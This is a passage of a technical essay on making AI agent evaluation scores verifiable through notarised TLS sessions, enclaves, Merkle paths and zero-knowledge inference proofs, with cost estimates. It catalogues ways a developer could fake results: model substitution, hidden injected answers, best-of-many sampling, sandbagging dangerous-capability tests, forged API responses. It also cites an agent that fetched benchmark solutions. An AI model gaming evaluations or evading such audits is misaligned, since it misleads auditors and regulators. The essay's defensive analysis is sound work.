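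The theorem also requires a proof for every tool, including those that don't use HTTPS. Suppose the model asks the shell for the contents of a file. The developer's machine runs the command, and the harness inserts the output into the next model request. If the harness inserts invented output, the notary signs a genuine session that contains false data. Shell output therefore needs its own evidence, for example from an enclave, a zkVM or a sandbox that the auditor runs.

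The theorem assumes an agent with one reasoning core that calls its tools in sequence. Grigor and colleagues do not cover agents that work in parallel or direct other agents, which they leave to future work.

### One long channel or many short ones

The simplest design would keep one notarised connection to the model's API open for the whole task. But the harness and the notary have to set a limit on how much data the connection can carry before they open it, and a higher limit takes longer to prepare for. The harness also has to resend the whole conversation with every request.

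In the experiment by Grigor and colleagues, each round adds a 500-byte request and a 1 KB response. Request 32 repeats the previous 31 rounds, so it is about 47 KB long. A single channel would have to carry about 760 KB of requests over 32 rounds, although the conversation is only 48 KB. In practice, the single channel reached its limit after six messages, and preparing it took about 9.8 seconds.

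The harness and the notary therefore open a new channel for every model call. While the model answers one request, they prepare further channels with capacities of M, 2M, 3M and so on, so that one of the right size is ready for the next. The same notaries then managed 32 rounds, and preparation took about 1.5 seconds. A single message in a short session took about 2.5 seconds, compared with 2.1 in the single channel.

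### What notarised model calls cost

The table shows the average time for one message, with multiples of the direct-call time in brackets. Grigor and colleagues ran the agent's software on a cloud machine with 4 virtual processors and 16 GB of memory. Their own notary accepted up to 64 KB in each direction per session. The enclave relay receives the request in readable form and forwards it, as in Town Crier.

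| Model | Direct call | Enclave relay | Notary, round 1 | Notary, round 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 3B | 0.75 s | 0.76 s (1.00) | 1.33 s (1.77) | 5.94 s (7.89) |
| Mistral 8B | 0.90 s | 1.06 s (1.18) | 1.59 s (1.77) | 6.03 s (6.70) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.80 s | 1.97 s (1.09) | 2.46 s (1.37) | 6.61 s (3.67) |
| GPT-4o | 2.18 s | 2.29 s (1.05) | 3.30 s (1.51) | 7.30 s (3.35) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.59 s | 4.68 s (1.02) | 5.34 s (1.16) | 8.86 s (1.93) |

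The overhead given in the abstract, "typically under 3×", holds for all five models in round 1 but only for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in round 32. The claim looks better over a whole session. Claude Haiku 4.5 took 136 seconds for 32 notarised rounds, 2.4 times the roughly 58 seconds they would take at the speed of a direct call. However, the direct times come from a single short message. A direct call with 47 KB of context would probably take longer, so the ratios for round 32 are somewhat too high.

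The added time is more informative than the ratio. In round 32, the notary added between 4.3 and 5.2 seconds to every model's answer. The ratios differ mainly because Mistral 3B answers in under a second and Claude Sonnet 4.5 takes more than four seconds. The notary would hardly slow models that reason for a minute before answering, at least at this context length.

These conditions are favourable because the notary was in a data centre 5 milliseconds away, on a connection of about 5 gigabits per second, and MPC mode slows down considerably over longer distances. Running the notary inside an enclave added another 12% to the session, which seems worthwhile because it makes the notary harder to corrupt.

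Grigor and colleagues compare their results with a zero-knowledge proof that takes about 15 seconds for LeNet-5, an image classifier with 61,000 parameters. Newer proof systems handle models thousands of times larger, so the comparison now overstates the notary's advantage.

### A trading agent

As a case study, Grigor and colleagues built VeriTrade, an agent that manages a cryptocurrency portfolio. It gets prices from CoinGecko and predictions from the betting site Polymarket, uses Claude Haiku 4.5 to decide what to do, and places the trade on an exchange. Each trade comes with a log that anyone can check.

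VeriTrade attests the market data through an enclave relay because the data is public. It attests the model calls through a notary because they contain an API key and may contain private instructions. A decision took 5.8 seconds on average over 20 runs, compared with 4.2 seconds when the model calls also went through the enclave relay. Using the notary instead of the relay added 1.6 seconds, and the difference from an agent without any evidence would be slightly larger.

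That hardly matters to an agent that trades periodically. Such an agent is also an easy case because it reads a small amount of data before making a decision. Agents in long evaluations accumulate much more text.

### Contexts of 100,000 tokens

A token of English text takes roughly 4 bytes, so a context of 100,000 tokens is about 400 KB. The channels in the experiment could hold about 16,000 tokens, less than a sixth of that. An agent that reads a few long web pages or log files can exceed their capacity within several turns.

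Attesting larger channels would take a lot of traffic. TLSNotary's *Frequently Asked Questions* estimates that MPC mode uploads 10 MB per kilobyte of request, so a single 400 KB request would take about 4 GB. If the context of each invoice task grew evenly to 100,000 tokens over 20 turns, the model requests would total 4.2 MB per task. Attesting them would take about 42 GB of upload per task and 4.2 TB for all 100 tasks, or more than nine hours at a gigabit per second.

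Grigor and colleagues suggest that the agent could periodically summarise its older turns, as coding assistants already do. This keeps the requests short but changes the agent, so the score would apply only to an agent that does the same. The summary must also come from an attested model call, because a summary written by the harness could include the answer.

Proxy mode would be much faster. In TLSNotary's benchmarks, proving 50 KB of response text took about 1.5 seconds on a 100-megabit connection. If requests take as long to prove as responses and the time grows in proportion to length, 400 KB of requests would take about 12 seconds. The developer could also use a temporary API key, cancel it after the test, and then reveal each request in full, which should make most of this proof unnecessary.

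### When the developer owns the model's address

If a developer evaluates its own confidential model, it also runs the server that answers requests to the model. The notary can attest that this server sent certain outputs, but not which weights produced them. The composition theorem doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that services don't collude with the host, and here the same company runs both.

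An inference proof limits the model's relation to outputs that weights with the hash H(W) produce, whereas a notarised session in effect lets it contain whatever the listed address returned. The identity document names a model, but only as a label in the request, and the developer's server can accept that label and run something else.

The developer could therefore do any of the following without forging a session:

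- It could pass the requests on to a stronger model, as with the "currency API" on its own domain.
- It could have the server add a hidden instruction with the correct total before the model reads the request.
- It could generate 50 answers to each request and return the best one. The notary would see one session per turn, so counting sessions wouldn't reveal the other 49 answers.
- On a test for dangerous capabilities, it could use a weaker model or limit how long the model reasons.

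Customers of commercial APIs have a similar problem. *NanoZK* (2026) points out that providers can substitute cheaper models, reduce the precision of the weights without saying so, or return stored outputs. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) adds that customers can't verify the hidden prompt or the reasoning budget either. Unlike customers, who mainly have to worry about getting a worse model than the one advertised, auditors also have to worry about getting a better one.

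Once a model is on the market, the auditor can roughly check the developer's log by opening an ordinary account under another name, running the same 100 tasks with its own harness and comparing the scores. If the log shows 71 solved tasks and the anonymous run solves 20, the two runs almost certainly didn't use the same system. But if a system solves 71% of tasks on average, the difference between two runs of that same system has a standard deviation of about 6 tasks, so a gap of 10 could easily be chance. The check also fails if the server recognises the tasks.

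To rule out model substitution, the developer has to prove the inference or run the model in an enclave that measures the weights. Song's design attaches a zero-knowledge proof to an individual API response without revealing the weights or hidden prompts. In one test, a proof for Qwen3-0.6B, an open model with 0.6 billion parameters, took 450 seconds on a graphics card. With such a proof, the auditor needs a notary only for the tool calls.

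### Tests in which the log is good evidence

The problem disappears when the model belongs to somebody else. Many companies rent a model from a large provider, build an agent on it and submit scores to public benchmarks. The provider gains little by cheating for one of its many customers, so VET's assumption is plausible. A notarised log shows that the company used the advertised model. If the log reveals the full requests, it also shows that the company didn't insert any answers. An auditor could have used such a log to find the Terminal-Bench submitter whose agent fetched solutions and put them into its own instructions. Auditors would still need separate evidence about the sandbox.

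A notarised session is also good evidence of what another company's model returned when it simulated a tool or judged the agent's answers, as long as that company has no stake in the score.

An outside evaluator can also use a notarised log to prove what it did. Suppose a research group reports that a company's model helped with 30 of 100 harmful requests, and the company replies that the group invented the transcripts or changed the prompts. With the log, the group can show what it sent to the company's server and what came back. Here the evaluator is the untrusted host, and the company has no reason to make its own model look dangerous.

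Courts already face a similar question with chatbot conversations. *VCT* (Xing, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites lawsuits against Character Technologies and OpenAI in which the plaintiffs submitted complete conversations as evidence. Nobody could check these records cryptographically, so the courts had to rely on seized devices, admissions, or the assumption that nobody had changed the platform's logs.

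A notarised log of an agent's calls is much better evidence of a model's failures than of its safety. If the company's server recognises the evaluator's account, the company can make the model answer more cautiously than it would for ordinary customers, and the log would accurately record those refusals. The evaluator can also publish only the worst of many runs, unless it registered the runs in advance.

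### When a router stands between the agent and the service

Many agents contact models and tools through a router, such as OpenRouter, which holds the accounts and API keys for many services and forwards the agent's requests. The router can read or change everything that passes through it, or send a request for an expensive model to a cheaper one. *TrustedARI* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol to prevent this.

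In TrustedARI, the agent and the router act together as one TLS client, as in DECO, but they divide the keys differently. The agent gets the handshake keys, so it can check the server's certificate itself. Each holds a share of the key for outgoing data, so they can only write a request together. The agent contributes the prompt and the router contributes its API key, and neither sees the other's part. Only the agent gets the key for incoming data, after committing to its share of that key. The router relays the encrypted response but can't read it. To get paid, the router requires a zero-knowledge proof of a single field, such as the number of tokens used.

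An auditor could take the router's place in the invoice test. The auditor could use its own courier account without showing the developer the key, and it would hold the encrypted responses as they arrived from the courier. TrustedARI also uses TLS 1.3, which TLSNotary doesn't support.

However, Li and colleagues assume that the service is honest, so TrustedARI doesn't solve the problem of a developer that owns the model's address. They also assume that the agent and the router follow the protocol, although each may lie about its own inputs or try to learn the other's secrets. Li and colleagues argue that breaking the protocol while building a request would mostly make the request fail, and they outline how to strengthen this part with additional overhead.

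The payment proof isn't enough to verify the courier's prices either. As specified, it checks only a field's name, value and depth in the JSON response, so it can't distinguish the courier's economy price from the express one.

TrustedARI also uses a lot of traffic. Setting up a connection takes about 134 MB per service, and the agent can then reuse it. On ten real APIs, with requests averaging 543 bytes, building a request took 1.3 seconds of computation and 43 MB of traffic, and proving the payment field took 3.5 seconds. If traffic grows in proportion to request length, a 400 KB request would take over 30 GB, so the protocol is better suited to short tool calls than to long model contexts.

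### Logs that the services sign

Several recent proposals would remove the need for a notary by having the services sign their own records. *AEX* (2026) extends existing model APIs with signed statements that cover the request and the complete output. In *Notarized Agents* (2026), every service that an agent contacts signs a receipt, encrypts it for the agent's owner and publishes it in a public log. The owner can then find calls that the host left out of its own records, whereas a notarised log can't reveal calls made without the notary. In an evaluation, the auditor could take the owner's role. As with signed web pages, the obstacle is that the bank and the courier would have to take part.

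Xing and colleagues propose that the user and the model's provider both sign a Merkle root covering all the conversations in an account. If the user regenerates an answer, the new answer starts a separate branch and the old one stays in the tree. Deleting a conversation leaves a marker. For an outside evaluator with an account at the provider, this would make repeated attempts visible, unless the evaluator had a second account. For 21 KB of text, the signatures and hashes add only 0.9% to the size. The scheme wouldn't prevent a developer testing its own model from hiding repeated attempts, because the developer would sign as both user and provider and could sign a different history if it disliked the first one.

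A common format for such logs would also help auditors, because one program could then check logs from many agents. Grigor and colleagues count the lack of a common format among the obstacles to using VET. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026), a draft submitted to the IETF, describes a signed record of an agent's messages, tool calls, reasoning and system events. But if the host signs the record, the signature shows only that the host vouches for it.

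## Can all the turns be joined in one proof?

A notarised log of a developer's own model shows what the developer's server returned, but not which weights produced it. The developer can fill this gap by proving the model's computation and combining that proof with the evidence for the tool responses. Ideally, the auditor would check one short proof covering all 100 invoice tasks.

### The full statement

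For each task, the registration determines the hash of the weights H(W), the beacon value B, the root R of the saved pages, the starting state root S_0 of the sandbox, the list of allowed servers and the notary's public key. The developer then claims to know weights W, an API key and a trace of 20 turns that meet these conditions:

1. The weights W have the hash H(W).
2. The context h_t contains the registered prompt and then the outputs and responses of all earlier turns, in order.
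3. The model wrote y_t = F(W, h_t, ρ_t), with the randomness ρ_t = Hash(B ∥ task ∥ t).
4. The request is q_t = Inject(Parse(y_t)).
5. The response r_t has evidence that fits its source. A saved page needs a Merkle path to R. A shell command needs a proof that it changed the state root from S_{t−1} to S_t and printed r_t. A live page needs the notary's signature on a session with an allowed server that contains q_t and r_t.
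6. The running hash is C_t = Hash(C_{t−1} ∥ y_t ∥ q_t ∥ r_t ∥ S_t), where C_0 is the hash of the registration and the task number.
7. The checking script, applied to the files under S_20, gives the grade g.

A final step adds up the grades, checks that each task number from 1 to 100 occurs exactly once, and outputs the score, 71.

The running hash in condition 6 forms a hash chain. If the developer later changes a price in r_5, C_5 and every later value up to C_20 change. The chain therefore fixes the order and content of the whole run in 32 bytes. It doesn't show that any of the content is genuine, since a developer can compute a consistent chain over an invented trace.

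| Condition | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Context, request and hash chain | Provable now | Short programs that copy and hash text |
| Saved page | Provable now | A path of 17 hashes, though the auditor still has to trust whoever saved the page |
| Weights and model output | Provable at high cost | The proof has to cover every step of the model's computation |
| Shell command | Provable at high cost | A zkVM has to emulate an ordinary computer |
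| Live page | Rests on trust | The notary could collude with the developer |
| Grade | Provable now for the invoice script, at high cost for a large test suite | The cost depends on how long the checking code runs |

A single weak condition affects everything after it, because the model computes its later outputs from any forged text it has read. Zhou proves a similar result for chains of agents that pass work to each other. If one agent in the middle cannot be verified, nobody can trace the later agents' work back to a trusted starting point, even if each later agent computed correctly.

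With the full statement, the auditor of a live test no longer needs separate evidence that the agent had no other internet connection, because conditions 2 and 5 account for every byte the model reads. If a shell command secretly downloads a file, its output doesn't follow from the sandbox's previous state, so the developer can't prove that step.

### What has to happen during the run

Only the live web sessions need the notary to take part as they happen, because no later computation can show what the bank's or the courier's server sent. Before each session, the developer sends the notary the latest value C_{t−1}, and the notary signs it along with the session, so the signed quote fits only one history.

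The developer can generate the compute-heavy proofs minutes or days after the run, as in a fixed test. South and colleagues call this "predict, then prove". For an agent, the developer has to keep only the weights, the text of the trace and the evidence for the tool responses, and can recompute everything else.

Live responses can vary, so without the commitment the developer might repeat turn 5 until it gets a courier's quote it likes. When the notary signs the next session, at turn 12, it also signs C_11, which already contains the quote from turn 5. The notary would also notice a second session for turn 5.

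If all the data in a test is frozen and the sandbox always gives the same output for the same command, then the weights, the beacon value, the saved pages and the starting files determine the whole trace. The developer can't get a different trace by rerunning the task, so the auditor needs a live commitment only to enforce a time limit, by noting when C_20 arrives.

Delayed proofs also answer most of an objection in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026), which argues that zero-knowledge proofs are too slow for agents that must respond in under a second. In an evaluation, nobody is waiting for the proof. The paper also objects that a proof shows only that a model computed its answer correctly, not that the answer is true. That limit matters for a personal assistant, but an evaluation needs a faithful record of wrong answers too, and the checking script decides which answers are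 right.

However, the model that runs during the test must exactly match the one in the proof. Ordinary inference uses floating-point arithmetic, and its rounding can change with the software or with the other requests in the same batch. Solberg points out that one changed token alters every later token. His system, Sable, therefore defines a version of the model that uses only integers and fixes every rounding step.

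The integer version of Qwen2.5-32B picks the same most likely token as the usual 16-bit version at 86.3% of positions, so the two versions would almost never write the same 200-token output. The developer therefore has to run the integer version live, and the score applies to that version. For two newer models, Solberg found that using the integer version changed accuracy by at most 1.6 percentage points on MMLU and 1.7 points on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Small losses could add up over 20 turns, and on a test for dangerous capabilities those losses would benefit the developer.

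### Proofs that check earlier proofs

If the developer makes a separate proof for each turn, the auditor has to check 2,000 proofs and how they fit together. Recursion avoids this. The proof for turn t, π_t, covers a program that checks that π_{t−1} is a valid proof for the values C_{t−1} and S_{t−1}, and that turn t leads from these values to C_t and S_t. If π_20 is valid, all the earlier proofs are too, so the auditor needs only π_20.

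In this simple form, the prover can't finish turn 20 before turn 19. It can instead prove all the turns at the same time and repeatedly join the proofs in pairs. Each turn's proof includes the values the turn starts and ends with, and each joining proof checks that the first proof's end values match the second's starting values. Twenty turns need 19 joining proofs in five rounds. Joining the 100 tasks takes another 99, so the whole test needs 1,999 joining proofs.

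The time needed to make a joining proof depends on how much work it takes to check the proofs inside it. In Sable, checking a proof for 4,096 tokens takes 19 seconds on one processor core, including 4.2 million steps of the hash function BLAKE3. Solberg has built a circuit that proves each step in 2.8 microseconds, so the hashing alone would add about 12 seconds of proving. He hasn't yet finished the rest of the recursion.

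### The recursive chain in *Binding Agent ID*

*Binding Agent ID* (December 2025) presents a working prototype of such a chain, written for the zkVM RISC Zero. The system is meant to tie an agent to a responsible person, so the first proof shows that the operator's face matches a stored template, and the second shows that the agent's settings match a record on a blockchain. Each turn then adds one proof, whose program checks the previous proof and the TLS session with the model's API, carries out the tool call, and hashes the new state of the conversation.

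The prototype ran on a laptop-class Apple M1 computer with 16 GB of memory.

| Step | Time to prove | Proof size | Time to verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's face | 15.0 s | 238 KB | 14 ms |
| Agent's settings | 31.4 s | 488 KB | 28 ms |
| Turn 1 | 40.1 s | 737 KB | 43 ms |
| Turn 2 | 37.7 s | 987 KB | 74 ms |
| Turn 3 | 38.3 s | 1,236 KB | 93 ms |

Proving time stays roughly constant from turn to turn, so 20 turns would take about 13 minutes, and all 100 invoice tasks about 21 hours on this machine. The measured proofs grow by about 250 KB per turn, although the paper's appendix gives a constant size of 150 to 250 KB. At turn 20 they would reach about 5.5 MB, which is still easy to send and check.

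The more serious problem is the evidence for the API's responses. The agent's own machine records the TLS session and gives the zkVM the recording and the session keys. No second party holds back a share of the keys, so the objection to DECO's strawman protocol applies. The developer can replace the API's reply with its own text, and the proof for that turn and the later proofs that build on it will still be valid. *Binding Agent ID* argues that nobody can change the data without breaking the tag, which is true only for an attacker who doesn't have the key. The paper's threat model includes an adversary who controls the agent's machine and forges API responses, so the system should stop this attack.

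A fairly simple repair would be for the program to check a notary's signature on the session instead of the session itself. The recursive chain could stay as it is.

Even then, the proof wouldn't cover the model, which runs on a remote service. The chain shows at most what that service returned. Zhou describes *Binding Agent ID* as a proof of the transformer's complete computation at about 120 seconds per interaction, but its program never runs the transformer. An auditor who relied on that description would wrongly think the proof rules out a substituted model.

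### Why long contexts cost more

A proof of the model's output has to cover the text the model read as well as the text it wrote, because each new token depends on several internal values that the transformer computes for every earlier token in its context. If the developer proves each turn of a 20-turn run separately, it proves the system prompt 20 times, the first turn's response 19 times, and so on.

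The direct way of proving a model's writing is even worse, since it makes one proof for every generated token. *zkAgent* (Wang, Lou et al., 2026) instead proves the whole transcript at once. This works because a transformer uses a causal mask, so each position can depend only on earlier positions. If the developer runs the model once over the finished transcript, the position before each generated token gives the same prediction as it did during the original run. One proof of that pass can therefore cover every token the model wrote in all 20 turns.

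The numbers inside the model must also match in both runs. Systems that use integers have to choose a scale for each set of values. If the scale depended on the whole text, a web page from turn 12 could change the calculation for turn 3. Wang, Lou and colleagues choose scales that depend only on the weights.

The shortcut also requires that the harness only append to the context. If the harness summarises old turns or removes the model's earlier reasoning, the context at turn 12 no longer starts with the context at turn 11, and the developer needs another pass for each rewritten version. Summarising old turns reduces traffic for notarised logs, but here it would add work.

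A third approach is to commit to the internal values of the earlier tokens and reuse them. Song does this within a single request and reports that the part of the attention proof that grows with context length shrinks by more than a factor of 100.

### What it costs to prove a model's output

Most of these proof systems avoid repeating the model's large matrix multiplications. To check that A·B = C, a verifier can pick a random vector x and compare A·(B·x) with C·x. This takes far less work than multiplying the matrices, and a wrong C would almost certainly fail. The sumcheck protocol, which many of the systems use, extends this idea so that the verifier doesn't need the matrices and ends by checking one value at one random point.

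Other parts of a transformer are less convenient to prove, including the softmax function, which turns scores into probabilities. Provers usually handle these by showing that each input and its output appear together in a table of correct pairs. Allen and colleagues write that these steps, and converting ordinary numbers into a form suitable for proofs, often account for most of the work of proving.

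Sable's arithmetic works modulo a prime p of about 2³¹, which makes it fast on graphics cards. However, an equation can hold modulo p without holding for the actual integers, and a prover could exploit this to claim a wrong result. Solberg therefore proves bounds on every quantity. For example, a sum of 2¹⁵ products of 8-bit numbers stays below 2²⁹, so it can't wrap around p. A proof for 16,384 tokens of Qwen2.5-32B involves about 600 billion intermediate values, which is too many to store. The prover instead goes through the model layer by layer and recomputes values when it needs them.

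Solberg also reports figures for zkLLM, zkGPT and FlashProve. *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, a secondary source by noze, takes its Llama-3 figure from a 2025 preprint that doesn't describe its test setup.

| System | Model | Hardware | Reported time |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | Up to 13 billion parameters | Graphics card | Under 15 minutes per inference |
| zkGPT (2025) | GPT-2 | Processor | About 22 s per proof |
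| 2025 preprint | Llama-3, 8 billion parameters | One processor core | 150 s per token |
| NanoZK (2026) | GPT-2 size | 12 graphics cards | About 2 minutes, a projection |
| zkAgent (2026) | GPT-2 | Not stated in the summary of results | 0.40 s per token for 512 tokens |
| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, which uses 16 billion of its 401 billion parameters for each token | One Nvidia H100 | 1,024-token windows at 111 tokens per second |
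| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | One Nvidia RTX PRO 6000 | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 s (0.023 s per token) |

The times aren't directly comparable, because a proof can cover one generated token, a whole transcript or a fixed window, and the hardware differs too. By Solberg's own comparison, Sable is 40 to 64 times as fast as zkLLM per parameter and token. Wang, Lou and colleagues report that their system is 767 times as fast as zkGPT, which implies that zkGPT takes about 307 seconds per token, far more than the 22 seconds in the table. Both numbers can be right, because their comparison probably ran zkGPT on much longer contexts.

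*NanoZK* proves each layer separately, so many machines can share the work. Proving one of the two parts of a layer takes about 6.3 seconds at every size *NanoZK* tested. But when several proofs ran on one processor, competition for memory limited the speed-up to 2.66 times. The two-minute projection assumes that separate graphics cards avoid this problem.

DeepProve and Jolt Atlas also target language models. In their survey, Allen and colleagues describe DeepProve as an open-source system that combines techniques from zkLLM and zkGPT. They regard systems like DeepProve as early-stage infrastructure, not a replacement for ordinary inference. Jolt Atlas adapts a zkVM to work directly with a model's arrays of numbers and so far targets small models.

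### A budget for the 20-turn run

Solberg gives three timings for Qwen2.5-32B: 92.5 seconds for one sequence of 4,096 tokens, 253 seconds for four such sequences together, and 398 seconds for one sequence of 16,384 tokens. From these we can estimate the time for a single sequence of n tokens, in seconds:

T(n) ≈ 39 + 0.0101·n + 0.00000072·n²

The squared term comes from attention, the step that compares each token with all the earlier ones. It makes up 49% of the total at 16,384 tokens, which agrees with Solberg's remark that attention is about half of the work at that length. At 100,000 tokens it would make up 87%.

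The table shows the formula's results for two versions of the invoice task. The context grows evenly over the 20 turns, to 16,384 tokens in the first version and 100,000 in the second. The price is calculated from Solberg's figure of 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token proof on a rented graphics card.

| Final context | Method | One task | 100 tasks on one card | Price for 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
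| 16,384 tokens | One pass over the transcript | 6.6 minutes | 11 hours | $28 |
| 16,384 tokens | A proof for each turn | About 65 minutes | About 4.5 days | About $270 |
| 100,000 tokens | One pass over the transcript | About 2.3 hours | About 10 days | About $570 |
| 100,000 tokens | A proof for each turn | About 17.5 hours | About 73 days | About $4,400 |

The last two rows go far beyond the longest sequence that Solberg tested, and a prover might run out of memory before finishing. The first row uses a measured time. With 100 cards, the developer could finish those proofs in under seven minutes.

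By comparison, at the preprint's 150 seconds per token, proving a single task with 4,000 generated tokens would take about a week on one core. Proving inference has therefore become practical enough that a regulator could reasonably ask a developer to do it, at least for a model of 32 billion parameters. Developers of the largest confidential models don't usually publish their sizes, and proving inference for a model ten times as large would probably take about ten times as much computation.

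But this budget is for a proof that isn't zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that a closed model's weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs, and he recommends the current system for models with public weights. One pass per task uses 100 proofs per test, while one proof per turn uses 2,000, so ten tests with a proof per turn would reach the limit. The auditor would also receive 11 to 50 GB of proofs for the 100 tasks and need 30 to 90 minutes to check them on one core.

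FlashProve hides the weights, and its proofs are only about 18.8 MB each, but Solberg's description shows why the speed in the table doesn't carry over to agents. By default, each proof checks one token, the most likely one to follow a 1,024-token window. At 111 tokens per second, a window takes about 9 seconds, so a 200-token output would take about half an hour. An optional mode checks every token of a stored reply, but against a looser rule than picking the most likely token. FlashProve doesn't check random sampling, and it accepts truncated replies, so a tool call at the end of an agent's reply could be missing.

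### Published proofs of agent runs

A brief search on 4 December 2026 found no published proof of a complete tool-using evaluation, from the committed weights to the final score. *zkAgent* comes closest. Its single final proof covers the model's computation, from the first lookup of each token to the choice of the next, and the tool responses. Each response has its own proof, which is a zkVM proof for tools that the prover can run and a proof about the TLS session for web services.

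Wang, Lou and colleagues report that a real run of a coding assistant took 99.74 seconds to prove and 0.28 seconds to verify. They designed the system for users who suspect that a provider has swapped the model or invented tool responses. An auditor is in nearly the same situation, but the headline results are for single runs and don't include a grade or a set of tasks. Lou's personal page lists the paper as under review at the USENIX Security conference, so reviewers may still find errors.

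Whether a proof of a TLS session can be trusted depends on who holds the session keys. If the provider in *zkAgent* holds all of them, it can forge a web response in the same way as the operator in *Binding Agent ID*. An auditor should therefore ask who else took part in each session before looking at the proof.

Song's design covers much of the rest of a commercial service. The statement to prove includes how the service encodes the request, the hidden prompt, the stopping rules, the tool-call format, and an encrypted link from each turn to earlier turns. These are conditions 2 to 4 of the full statement. The tool's response enters as part of the next request, and the auditor would still need a Merkle path or a notary's signature for it.

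### Running the model again

Rerunning a model to check its output takes about as much computation as the original run, whereas a Sable proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens. Zhou proposes rerunning as the normal method when no secure hardware is available. The verifier runs the declared model on the recorded input with the same random seed, and the output passes if the share of matching characters reaches a threshold θ. Each record of an interaction also contains a hash of the previous one, as in the hash chain above, and both parties sign it.

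The result depends heavily on the model and the task. Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 reproduced 98.7% of its characters on average, while Kimi K2.5 reproduced only 16.9%. Zhou sets θ at 0.98 for agents that write code and lowers it to 0.10 for agents that write prose, because the same model often phrases the same answer differently.

The 10% threshold for prose seems too low to be useful. Zhou reports that outputs from different providers match in 11.4% of their characters on average. This is above the threshold, though he calls it well below, so a substituted model would pass more easily than he suggests. He also recommends combining four similarity measures, which should help.

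Even the strict threshold allows cheating that changes a test result. Suppose the model writes a 1,000-character file with the total 1,912.40, and the developer changes the total to 1,284.50, which turns a fail into a pass. Only four characters differ, so 99.6% of the file still matches if the measure compares characters one by one. For an evaluation, the auditor would have to require identical outputs, which requires software that always rounds in the same way.

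The auditor also needs somebody to run the model. Anyone can do this if the weights are public, but if they are secret, only the developer has them, and a developer that cheated the first time can cheat again. Zhou's method therefore suits agents built on a model rented from another company, or developers willing to put their weights into an enclave at a neutral host.

Allen and colleagues describe another fast method, the statistical proof of inference, which adds only milliseconds to each run. The developer commits to all the internal values of the run. The auditor then picks a random output value, follows a random path back through the layers, asks the developer to reveal the values and weights along that path, and checks that they are consistent. This can detect a developer that runs a different model, because a model that behaves differently also has different internal values. Researchers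 haven't yet shown that it stops a developer from making up the internal values, which a developer that forges answers would have good reason to do. Each check also reveals some of the weights, and these accumulate over many checks.

### An enclave for the model and a proof for the score

A mixed design uses each method where it adds the least overhead. The developer runs the model and the harness in an enclave on a graphics card, and the enclave measures the weights and signs each task's final chain value, C_20. Merkle paths tie the saved pages to R and the invoice file to S_20. After the run, a zkVM proves that the 100 traces match the signed chain values, that all the paths are valid, and that the checking script gives 71 passes.

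The last proof is small because the zkVM doesn't have to run the model. With 16,384 tokens per task, the traces contain about 6.5 MB of text. The program hashes this text twice, once for the chain and once for the pages, and follows 1,900 paths, which takes about 270,000 hash steps. If each hash step takes 5,000 cycles and each of the 100 signatures takes 10 million, the total is about 2.4 billion cycles.

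| Part of the test | Method | Cost for 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Model outputs and harness | Enclave on a graphics card | Under 5% more computing time, by Nvidia's figure |
| Saved pages | Merkle paths | About 1 MB |
| Live calls, if the test has any | TLSNotary in MPC mode | About 12 minutes and 6 GB |
| Shell commands | The auditor reruns them | About as long as the original commands |
| Final score | zkVM proof on one graphics card | About 2 minutes and 10 cents |

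Proving the model's outputs in Sable would take 11 hours and $28 on one card, so the mixed design is much cheaper. It also works for models and contexts that no proof system can handle yet, and it hides the weights.

In exchange, the auditor has to trust the hardware. By the composition theorem of Grigor and colleagues, the whole result is safe only against a developer that can't break the chip. A developer that could break it could forge the signature on an invented run, and the final proof would still confirm that run's score. The enclave should therefore be in a neutral company's data centre.

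The final proof adds less security than it seems to. An auditor who already trusts the enclave can let it run the checking script and sign the score, as in *Attestable Audits*. A separate proof makes sense if the answers must stay out of the enclave because the developer's own code runs there. It is also useful when evidence comes from several enclaves and notaries, because one proof can check all the signatures so that later readers don't have to.

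The auditor can reduce its dependence on the chip by asking for inference proofs on a random sample of tasks. Suppose the developer broke the enclave and forged 30 of the 100 tasks to raise its score from 41 to 71. A random sample of ten tasks would have a 2.3% chance of missing every forged one. The ten proofs would take about 66 minutes on one card and cost under $3. The auditor has to draw the sample from a beacon value that appears after the developer has committed to all 100 traces, and the enclave has to run the same integer version of the model that the proofs cover. Until a zero-knowledge system can handle contexts this long, the developer also has to accept that each proof leaks a little of the weights.
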